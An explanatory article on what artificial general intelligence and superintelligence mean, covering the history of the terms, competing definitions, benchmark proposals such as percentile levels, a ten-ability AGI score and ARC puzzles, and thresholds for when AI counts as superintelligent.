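# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, and whether human intelligence is general

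## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Many definitions also require it to do them about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains. Narrow AI, the usual contrast to AGI, performs well in one domain or a few, sometimes better than any person.

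AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system. No person can match it at that task, but it has no use outside its field. An AGI, as most people picture it, would be one system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program, plan a household budget and pick up an unfamiliar card game, each about as well as an ordinary adult. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform people at nearly everything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for ASI at the best that large groups of human experts could achieve, and excludes AlphaFold because it is superhuman in only one domain.

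Several AI companies name AGI as their goal. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment while its meaning has shifted. AGI arrived several years ago under some older definitions, but others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

### Where the words come from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and thinking machines could set off an arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human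 mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers what are now called AGI and ASI. He did not separate them because even a machine that only reproduced human thought would never tire, and its owners could copy it rather than spend twenty years educating each new one. *Nanotechnology and International Security* therefore predicts that AI will probably go beyond human equivalence.

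AI researchers arrived at the phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". This is Goertzel's own account, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out in 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

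Its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasted the book's projects with the "narrow AI" that made up most of the field, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis or driving. The book described AGI as having some self-understanding and autonomy, solving varied problems in varied contexts, and learning to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Gubrud had defined AGI by whether it could take a person's place, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin defined it by breadth and learning, without comparing it to humans. People have used the term in both senses since.

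The editors had considered the existing term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", insulted programs like the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines really have minds. Goertzel liked that "general intelligence" echoed the g factor, a statistical factor that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The echo is a little misleading, because the g factor ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how wide the human range is compared with that of other possible minds.

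The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, in a paper published in a journal as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word. By 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had made artificial superintelligence (ASI) the top level on a scale of AI capability, and a 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues at the same company is about how AI might advance from AGI to ASI. In everyday speech, the distinction between the two terms has blurred. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI, or something else altogether, such as consciousness.

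### Breadth, level and learning

Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Usually they differ on how many tasks an AGI must be able to do, how well it must do them and compared with whom, or whether being able to learn them is enough.

Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they cover. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", while Legg's description covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, so a definition based on economic value could miss them. Definitions also differ on physical work. One of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's tests for AGI is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen,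 which requires a robot. Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general, but they do not require it for AGI.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), also by Goertzel, offers a rough practical test for narrowness, which is whether somebody generally has to reprogram the system to get it working again after a slight change in context or task. Breadth is still a matter of degree. Morris and colleagues give it only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records an objection to this by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into several levels. The objection seems right, because the two-valued scheme labels a system that handles forty kinds of office work and one that handles four thousand both as "general", even though the second is much broader.

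How capable an AI must be to count as AGI depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues call a system a "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults on most cognitive tasks. For writing in English, the comparison includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human level and treat "Competent AGI" as equivalent, but the two standards coincide only for skills that most adults have. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, for example, so matching the median radiologist is a much higher standard. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Legg is an author of all three papers, so the differences do not come from rival schools of thought. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) deals with the problem by splitting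 the term into three. "Weak" AGI performs at average human level, "partial" AGI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and "full" AGI handles roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at expert level or above.

Definitions also differ on whether general intelligence means being able to do tasks or being able to learn them. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, one of the first texts to use the new term, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". The roboticist Murray Shanahan later called for AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Definitions based on what a system can already do lead to very different conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview excerpted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge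 and relies on continual learning instead. He imagined a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn. This student would be extraordinary by a definition based on learning, but not by one based on present performance, because they could not hold down most jobs.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, turn some of this into a map with two axes. One axis separates AI that can *learn* to do tasks from AI that can *do* them out of the box. The other gives the scope of the tasks, in four versions:

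- anything at all
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything humans can do that is important

Voss's definition falls under learning and "anything at all". OpenAI's falls under doing and "anything humans can do that is important". Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning, with a scope that includes important tasks beyond human reach. Part of their reason is that learning can be measured by how quickly a system picks up new tasks, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. This is an advantage, but perhaps a smaller one than they suggest, since somebody still has to choose the new tasks and decide how much the system may know beforehand.

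This map has no separate axis for level of performance. "Anything humans can do" specifies which tasks count, but not whether the AI must match a beginner, a median adult or the best expert alive. The grid that Morris and colleagues use has axes for breadth and level but not for learning. They include learning under breadth, as one of the abilities a general system must have. Readers need both schemes to place a new definition of AGI.

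### General without being human-level

Breadth and level can vary independently, as four combinations show.

| Breadth | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Superhuman | A pocket calculator; AlphaFold |
| General | Below human level | The first large language models |
| General | Human level | AGI as most definitions describe it |
| General | Superhuman | ASI |

Musser gives the calculator and the early language models as examples. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but they could attempt an open-ended range of requests, including tasks nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that this range meant AGI had already arrived.

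Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but argued that AGI also requires sufficient performance, which a model lacks if it can attempt mathematics or programming but is not reliably correct. They classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general grade, which they define as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. It was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks. The second row of the table therefore also depends on the reference group, since those models were below the level of a skilled adult but not clearly below that of someone with no training in the task. Both sides were judging the same systems but disagreed about whether the word "general" should include a performance requirement.

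One argument for distinguishing generality from human-level performance does not depend on language models. People differ from other animals more in how many unrelated things they can learn than in any single skill. Spiders spin webs by instinct, while people can learn weaving, algebra and navigation without an instinct for any of them. Evolution produced this capacity for learning alongside much specialised equipment for tasks such as walking, throwing and outguessing rivals, and a designed mind might have the capacity without the equipment. Unlike a chess program, such a mind could take up law, botany or chess, even if it lost to an ordinary adult at most tasks. Breadth and human performance are easy to treat as one property because humans are the only species known to have so much breadth. This argument concerns only what is conceivable, and does not establish how weak a mind can become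 before it loses its breadth.

The same reasoning applies above the human level. *Generative AI vs. AGI* treats it as quite unlikely that humans have the maximum possible general intelligence, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

Many definitions of AGI use people as the model. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which measures AGI as a percentage score, calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this premise, writing that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". They argue that it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then cite people as its best example. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel grants that no real intelligence will ever be totally general but adds that some systems can be more general than others. On this view, people would be general to some unspecified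 degree.

If human intelligence is general in the relevant sense, an AI that matched people at every cognitive task would also be general, so human-level AI and general AI would be nearly the same goal. If people are instead specialists with an unusually wide specialty, the two goals differ. An AI could then match people at everything they do and be no more general than they are. Another could handle a far wider range of tasks than any person and still fail at some that a ten-year-old finds easy.

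## Tests that measure AI against human abilities

Measuring whether an AI "matches people at most cognitive tasks" requires choosing the tasks, the people, and a rule for combining many results into one verdict. The main proposals make these choices differently, and most leave at least one open.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues start by rating an AI on a single task. Testers give the task to the AI and to a sample of adults who have the relevant skill, then calculate the share of those adults the AI outperforms. An AI at the 50th percentile is "Competent" at the task, one at the 90th is "Expert", and one at the 99th is "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso"). A "Superhuman" AI outperforms everybody. Only the lowest level, "Emerging", has no percentile.

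A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most tasks. An AI that was Competent at most cognitive work, superhuman at chess and very bad at crosswords would be a Competent AGI.

A narrow system is easy to rate because it has only one task. Morris and colleagues rated the chess computer Deep Blue as Exceptional and the later chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. Rating a general system requires a list of tasks, which they deliberately do not provide. They leave open which tasks belong on the list, what proportion a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They therefore relied on an informed estimate rather than a test when they rated the 2023 ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI".

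Morris and colleagues describe the test they would like, a collection of realistic tasks that testers keep adding to. To show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level, testers would only have to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. They would show that it is one by checking that it kept passing as new tasks were added, until any remaining failures were too unusual to matter. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too. That makes it harder to show that a system is not an AGI than they suggest, since it could fail a few ordinary tasks and still pass.

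### Ten abilities and a percentage

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below that, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

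Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and divide those points among narrower abilities. Of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, four are for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. One adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to infer the unstated sorting rule from feedback. The points add up to an "AGI score", and the researchers count a system that reaches 100% as an AGI.

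They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
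| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models were weakest at long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and remember it later, and neither earned a point for it. In a typical question, the model has to summarize the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. GPT-5 scored next lowest on speed. It also got none of the four memory retrieval points for avoiding made-up facts and neither of the two points for visual reasoning.

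Users can partly work around these gaps. For example, a programmer can paste a large program into each conversation instead of relying on the model to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. Processing the pasted text each time takes a lot of computation, and the method fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context.

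The scores apply to GPT-4 and GPT-5, not to AI at the end of 2026. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only their totals, and no official score for a newer model seems to have followed. Anyone can produce an unofficial score, because the test consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

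It is also unclear what a real person would score. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not anyone with a college degree. One sample question requires an integral that many graduates could not do. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The 57% is a share of the available points, and without such comparisons nobody can say how far it is below a real well-educated adult's score.

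### When one ability is missing

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. High scores can therefore make up for a zero in the arithmetic mean but not in the geometric mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the ability profile along with the total.

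Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower *p* is, the more the lowest scores reduce the result. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. In the example with nine perfect scores, M(p) is 90 when *p* is 1, 81 when *p* is 0.5, and 0 when *p* is 0 or less. The overall average is about 36.

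By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's 58% is one point above the published total.) He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. He gets 16% because his formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve the figure, so it has little meaning. The overall average is much less sensitive to the choice of replacement.

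Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its only zero, for memory storage. Fourati considers an imaginary successor that scores 30 out of 100 for that ability and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but by his formula its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. Such a large increase for a modest improvement in one ability might be right if memory is what holds the system back, but the formula would give the same increase for any other ability that rose from 0 to 30.

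Using a geometric mean is a problem because some abilities matter more than others. A deaf person might score close to zero for auditory processing, which would absurdly put their general intelligence close to zero too. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70 out of 100 for on-the-spot reasoning if its points are added up, but only 19 when Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean, because it failed the small adaptation component.

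Fourati offers some support for the measure from another test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The strongest version of GPT-5 got about 18% on it, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to its average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. The measure is more useful as a warning that a model with a respectable average can still have a severe weakness.

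### Profiles against a human sample

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose that testers give the AI a wide range of cognitive tasks, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. For each of ten faculties, the testers would report the percentage of people the AI outperforms. They would not combine these results into a total score.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the DeepMind group does not treat speed as a faculty and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

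Testers should keep the tasks private, or "held out", so that no model can have seen the answers in training. They should test each faculty with several tasks in different formats, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

An AI might score above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe such an AI as matching at least half of the people in the sample, but it would be more evenly capable than most of them. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in every one. In people they are positively correlated, as the g factor reflects, so the true share would be larger, but it could not exceed half and would probably be much smaller.

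So far, the framework's example profiles are for imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public. They say they are building private ones with academic researchers.

They also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Modern AI products come with search engines and other tools, and Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole package. But when an AI looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues say, the people in the comparison should have the same tools. Morris and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. The software that connects a model to a test can also greatly affect its score. AGI Society's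 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work rather than mental abilities, requiring it to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A test would have to list the kinds of paid work, decide how much each one counts, compare the AI with the people who do it, and check whether the AI outperforms them in more than half. The charter does not explain how to do any of this. Weighting jobs by wages makes surgeons count for more than weighting them by number of workers does. "Most" work might include nursing and plumbing, or only what people can do at a computer. It is also unclear whether "outperform" means doing better work or doing the same work more cheaply.

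Morris and colleagues think the charter's definition best fits their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That seems too strict, because the definition does not require an AI to outperform nearly every worker in a field.

They also worry about tests that look at whether AI has taken over the work, because laws, ethics or customers' preferences might keep people in a job that an AI could do well. The charter's wording can avoid this problem if "outperform" refers to what the system can do. Revenue can mislead in the opposite direction. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

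Partial tests of the economic definition exist. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of methods by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a group of tests for "knowledge work", including GDPval-AA. Good results would show that an AI can do a sample of office tasks, which is well short of most economically valuable work. OpenAI itself has not spelled out the definition in more detail. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

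### Skill and the ability to acquire it

All of these tests measure what an AI can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that this is a mistake, because developers can "buy" skill at almost any known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data. For example, OpenAI trained Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

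Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition takes account of:

- priors, the knowledge that a system has before it starts
- experience, the practice or data that it gets
- generalization difficulty, how much the test situations differ from those it practiced on
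- scope, the range of tasks under consideration

In Chollet's formal version, the system practices a task and produces a "skill program". Testers freeze this program and score it on new situations. The program represents the system's skill at the task, and intelligence is a property of the process that produced the program. A high score indicates more intelligence if the system needed little prior knowledge and practice and if the new situations were very different from those it practiced on.

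Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only knowledge that people may have from birth about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet takes humans as the standard and rejects scales meant to cover all possible minds, such as the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that adds up performance over all computable environments.

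Chollet's approach would change the results of the ten-ability test considerably, because he wants to leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. General knowledge and mathematics are also largely acquired. Together these three abilities account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points and 18 of GPT-4's 27.

Efficiency is hard to calculate for a language model because nobody can list everything it learned from its vast training text. New puzzles avoid this problem only if they are unlike anything in that text. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. An elderly doctor might be slow to learn a new computer system and still be brilliant at diagnosis. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that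 it is the one true definition.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned how, so they can probably learn other things. In the 1970s, many people therefore expected that a computer would need general powers of reasoning to become chess champion. But Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves, and it was useless for anything except similar games.

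Intelligence tests depend on similar assumptions, including that people have not practiced the questions. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer did the thinking in such cases and the program only stored the result. The same problem arises when a language model's training data includes a test's answers. Machines may also get an easier version of a task. Burnell and colleagues note that language models receive text directly, so they don't have to recognize letters on a page.

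Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should focus on what a system can do and not on whether it thinks like a person. Their argument is convincing when the test is a sample of the work itself. If an AI translates a thousand varied contracts correctly, it can translate contracts, whatever method it uses. The argument is less convincing when testers use a few puzzles to draw conclusions about tasks they did not test, as tests of broad abilities are meant to do. Those conclusions rely on links between skills that psychologists found in people and that may not exist in machines.

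Another reply is to improve the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorized the answers, and they test many narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another. They also cite studies which found that many AI capabilities rise together with the amount of computing used in training. This suggests that a score on one test carries some information about others, but it doesn't show that a memory test measures the same ability in a model as in a person. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance in real work.

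### How the comparison group changes the verdict

Suppose that 10 in every 100 adults can read sheet music, and that an AI reads it better than half of those 10. The AI outperforms 95% of all adults, because 90% cannot read music at all. Among well-educated adults, perhaps 30 in 100 can read it. If the AI again beats half of the readers, it outperforms 85% of this group. Among people who can read music, it is only at the 50th percentile, and a professional pianist would beat it easily. Morris and colleagues compare AI only with people who have the relevant skill, so this AI would be rated Competent on their scale. It would be rated Expert if the comparison included all adults.

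Which group AI is compared with hardly matters for things that nearly everyone can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would be a failure compared with the median adult, a well-educated adult or an expert.

| Proposal | Comparison group | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues ("Competent AGI") | Adults with the relevant skill | Reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
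| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Score full marks in ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | No single pass mark; a percentile for each of ten faculties |
| OpenAI | Humans, presumably those who do the work | Outperform them at most economically valuable work |
| Chollet | Humans, with only inborn knowledge | Learn new tasks as efficiently |

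Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined whether several kinds of definition support the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported it. The levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten-ability test and Chollet's measure did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise does not settle whether the newest models qualify. The claim also sounds stronger than it is, because it compares AI with "a well-educated adult" but requires the AI to win only at "many" tasks, which the person making the claim can choose.

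## Where superintelligence begins

Disagreements about AGI are mostly about which ordinary people an AI has to match. A threshold for superintelligence compares AI with the most capable people, and has to specify whether they work alone or together and how far the AI must surpass them.

### Surpassing the best person

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far surpass even the best person in every intellectual activity. Good used this definition to argue that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument doesn't require the full definition, because a machine that far surpassed people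 at designing machines could start the same process even if it were poor at poetry.

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence allow exceptions in a few fields. In 1998, he required superiority in "practically every" field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tentatively defined a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He later specifies in the book that the comparison is with the best current human minds, but he doesn't quantify "greatly".

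The top level of the scale by Morris and colleagues requires an AI to outperform every human but sets no minimum margin. An AI that narrowly beat the best person at most tasks would be an ASI on their scale but would not meet Good's or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Others have tried to specify the margin. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the philosopher David Chalmers's definition of superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. That margin is large, but nobody has a scale that gives meaningful scores to both mice and humans.

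*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a calculation instead. Testers sort tasks into families, give them to the AI and to teams of experts under the same constraints, and work out a margin for each family:

m = (average AI score − average expert score) / (s / √n)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation across tasks of the gap between the two scores. The AI passes if *m* reaches a set value, such as 2, a common threshold for statistical significance. To count as superintelligent, it has to surpass the experts in every family, improve itself at an accelerating rate, and score almost perfectly on coordination and physical embodiment.

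The problem is that *m* measures how sure testers can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 81%, the experts average 80%, and *s* is 10 points. With 25 tasks, *m* is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, *m* is 2 and it passes, although its lead is still one point.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by the source of their advantage, which can be faster thinking, more minds or better thinking.

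Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do ...", meaning at least hundreds of times faster. His simplest example is a simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

This is the easiest form to test, because testers need only a clock and a way to check that the work is as good as a person's. They would have to time the AI on the full range of human tasks, since even a pocket calculator is extremely fast at arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This is evidence of speed in only one kind of work, and some of that speed may come from running many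 copies at once.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific communities are collective intelligences, but they fall short of this standard. In 1998, Bostrom had instead excluded them because he did not count them as intellects, since nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In the book, the group does not have to be a single mind. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If someone like Newton or Einstein is born once per 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

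Testers could call a group of AIs a collective superintelligence only if it far outperformed the best human organizations at many kinds of work. Adding more copies of an AI might not be enough to reach that level. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Groups do better at work they can divide into parts, although they lose some time to communication.

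In the discussion below the guide, one commenter doubts that 700,000 Einsteins would achieve much more than a few. The commenter estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew about as much, so the total would have hardly changed. The commenter blames the organization of science, because researchers cannot absorb or even notice most of what others publish. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, says each new experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The figures are rough and fit both explanations. AI copies that share everything they learn might avoid this decline if organization is the main cause, but not if the remaining problems are simply harder.

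A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do not develop complex language even after intensive training, and giving them more time or more companions would probably not change that.

This form is the hardest to demonstrate. The obvious evidence would be a solution to a problem that large groups of people could not solve in any reasonable time, but it is hard to show that they would have kept failing. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 result in which AI constructed a proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. The proof might have come from unusual insight or from a very long and fast search, and reading it may not reveal which.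 Bostrom expects quality to matter most for problems that nobody can solve piece by piece, perhaps including some strategic decisions and works of art. A more direct test would be to have the AI compete on such problems against many fast copies of an ordinary mind with far more total thinking time. If the AI still won, speed and numbers could not explain the difference.

Bostrom also distinguishes between what a system can do directly and what it could do after developing new technology, which he calls its "indirect reach". Any of the three forms could eventually create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. Humanity's is the same too, if people can eventually build a superintelligence. A useful threshold therefore has to limit how much new technology the humans in the comparison can invent.

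### Ten years of work by a research field

Genewein and colleagues set such a limit. Their ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human interest and activity. At minimum, it would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. It would also be faster, perhaps ten or more times, so it would need at most about a year.

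Tens of thousands of people is roughly the size of a specialized research field or a large corporation. If the group has 30,000 experts, the AI has to do better in one year than they could with 300,000 person-years of work.

The humans can recruit from the entire world population and organize themselves in whatever way suits the task, relying on either the best individual or a group of ideal size. For fiction, they would choose the best novelist, so an AI could not qualify by writing a better novel than a committee of 30,000. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They chose large human groups as the standard partly to avoid deciding whether those copies are one individual or many.

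Genewein and colleagues fix the date at 2010 because human performance improves with better tools and education. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to do this with 2010 technology. Real AI researchers did not come close to building an ASI between 2010 and 2020, which supports that judgment.

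With a fixed date, however, the threshold falls relative to what living people can do as technology improves. An AI in 2040 might outperform experts using 2010 technology but not those using 2040 technology, so calling it "superintelligent" would only mean that it outperformed people of the past.

Nobody can run the comparison either, because today's experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. Judges would instead have to estimate whether the AI could do more in a year than research fields achieved in the 2010s. But Genewein and colleagues intend the figures as an illustration, not a test. They regard intelligence as a continuum and think AGI and ASI only need to be clearly far apart on it.

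They also consider defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of humans. This "human obsolescence" definition would not need a fixed date, because the humans could use whatever tools they had. Chess shows how it differs from merely outperforming people. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, computers were better than people, but a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone.

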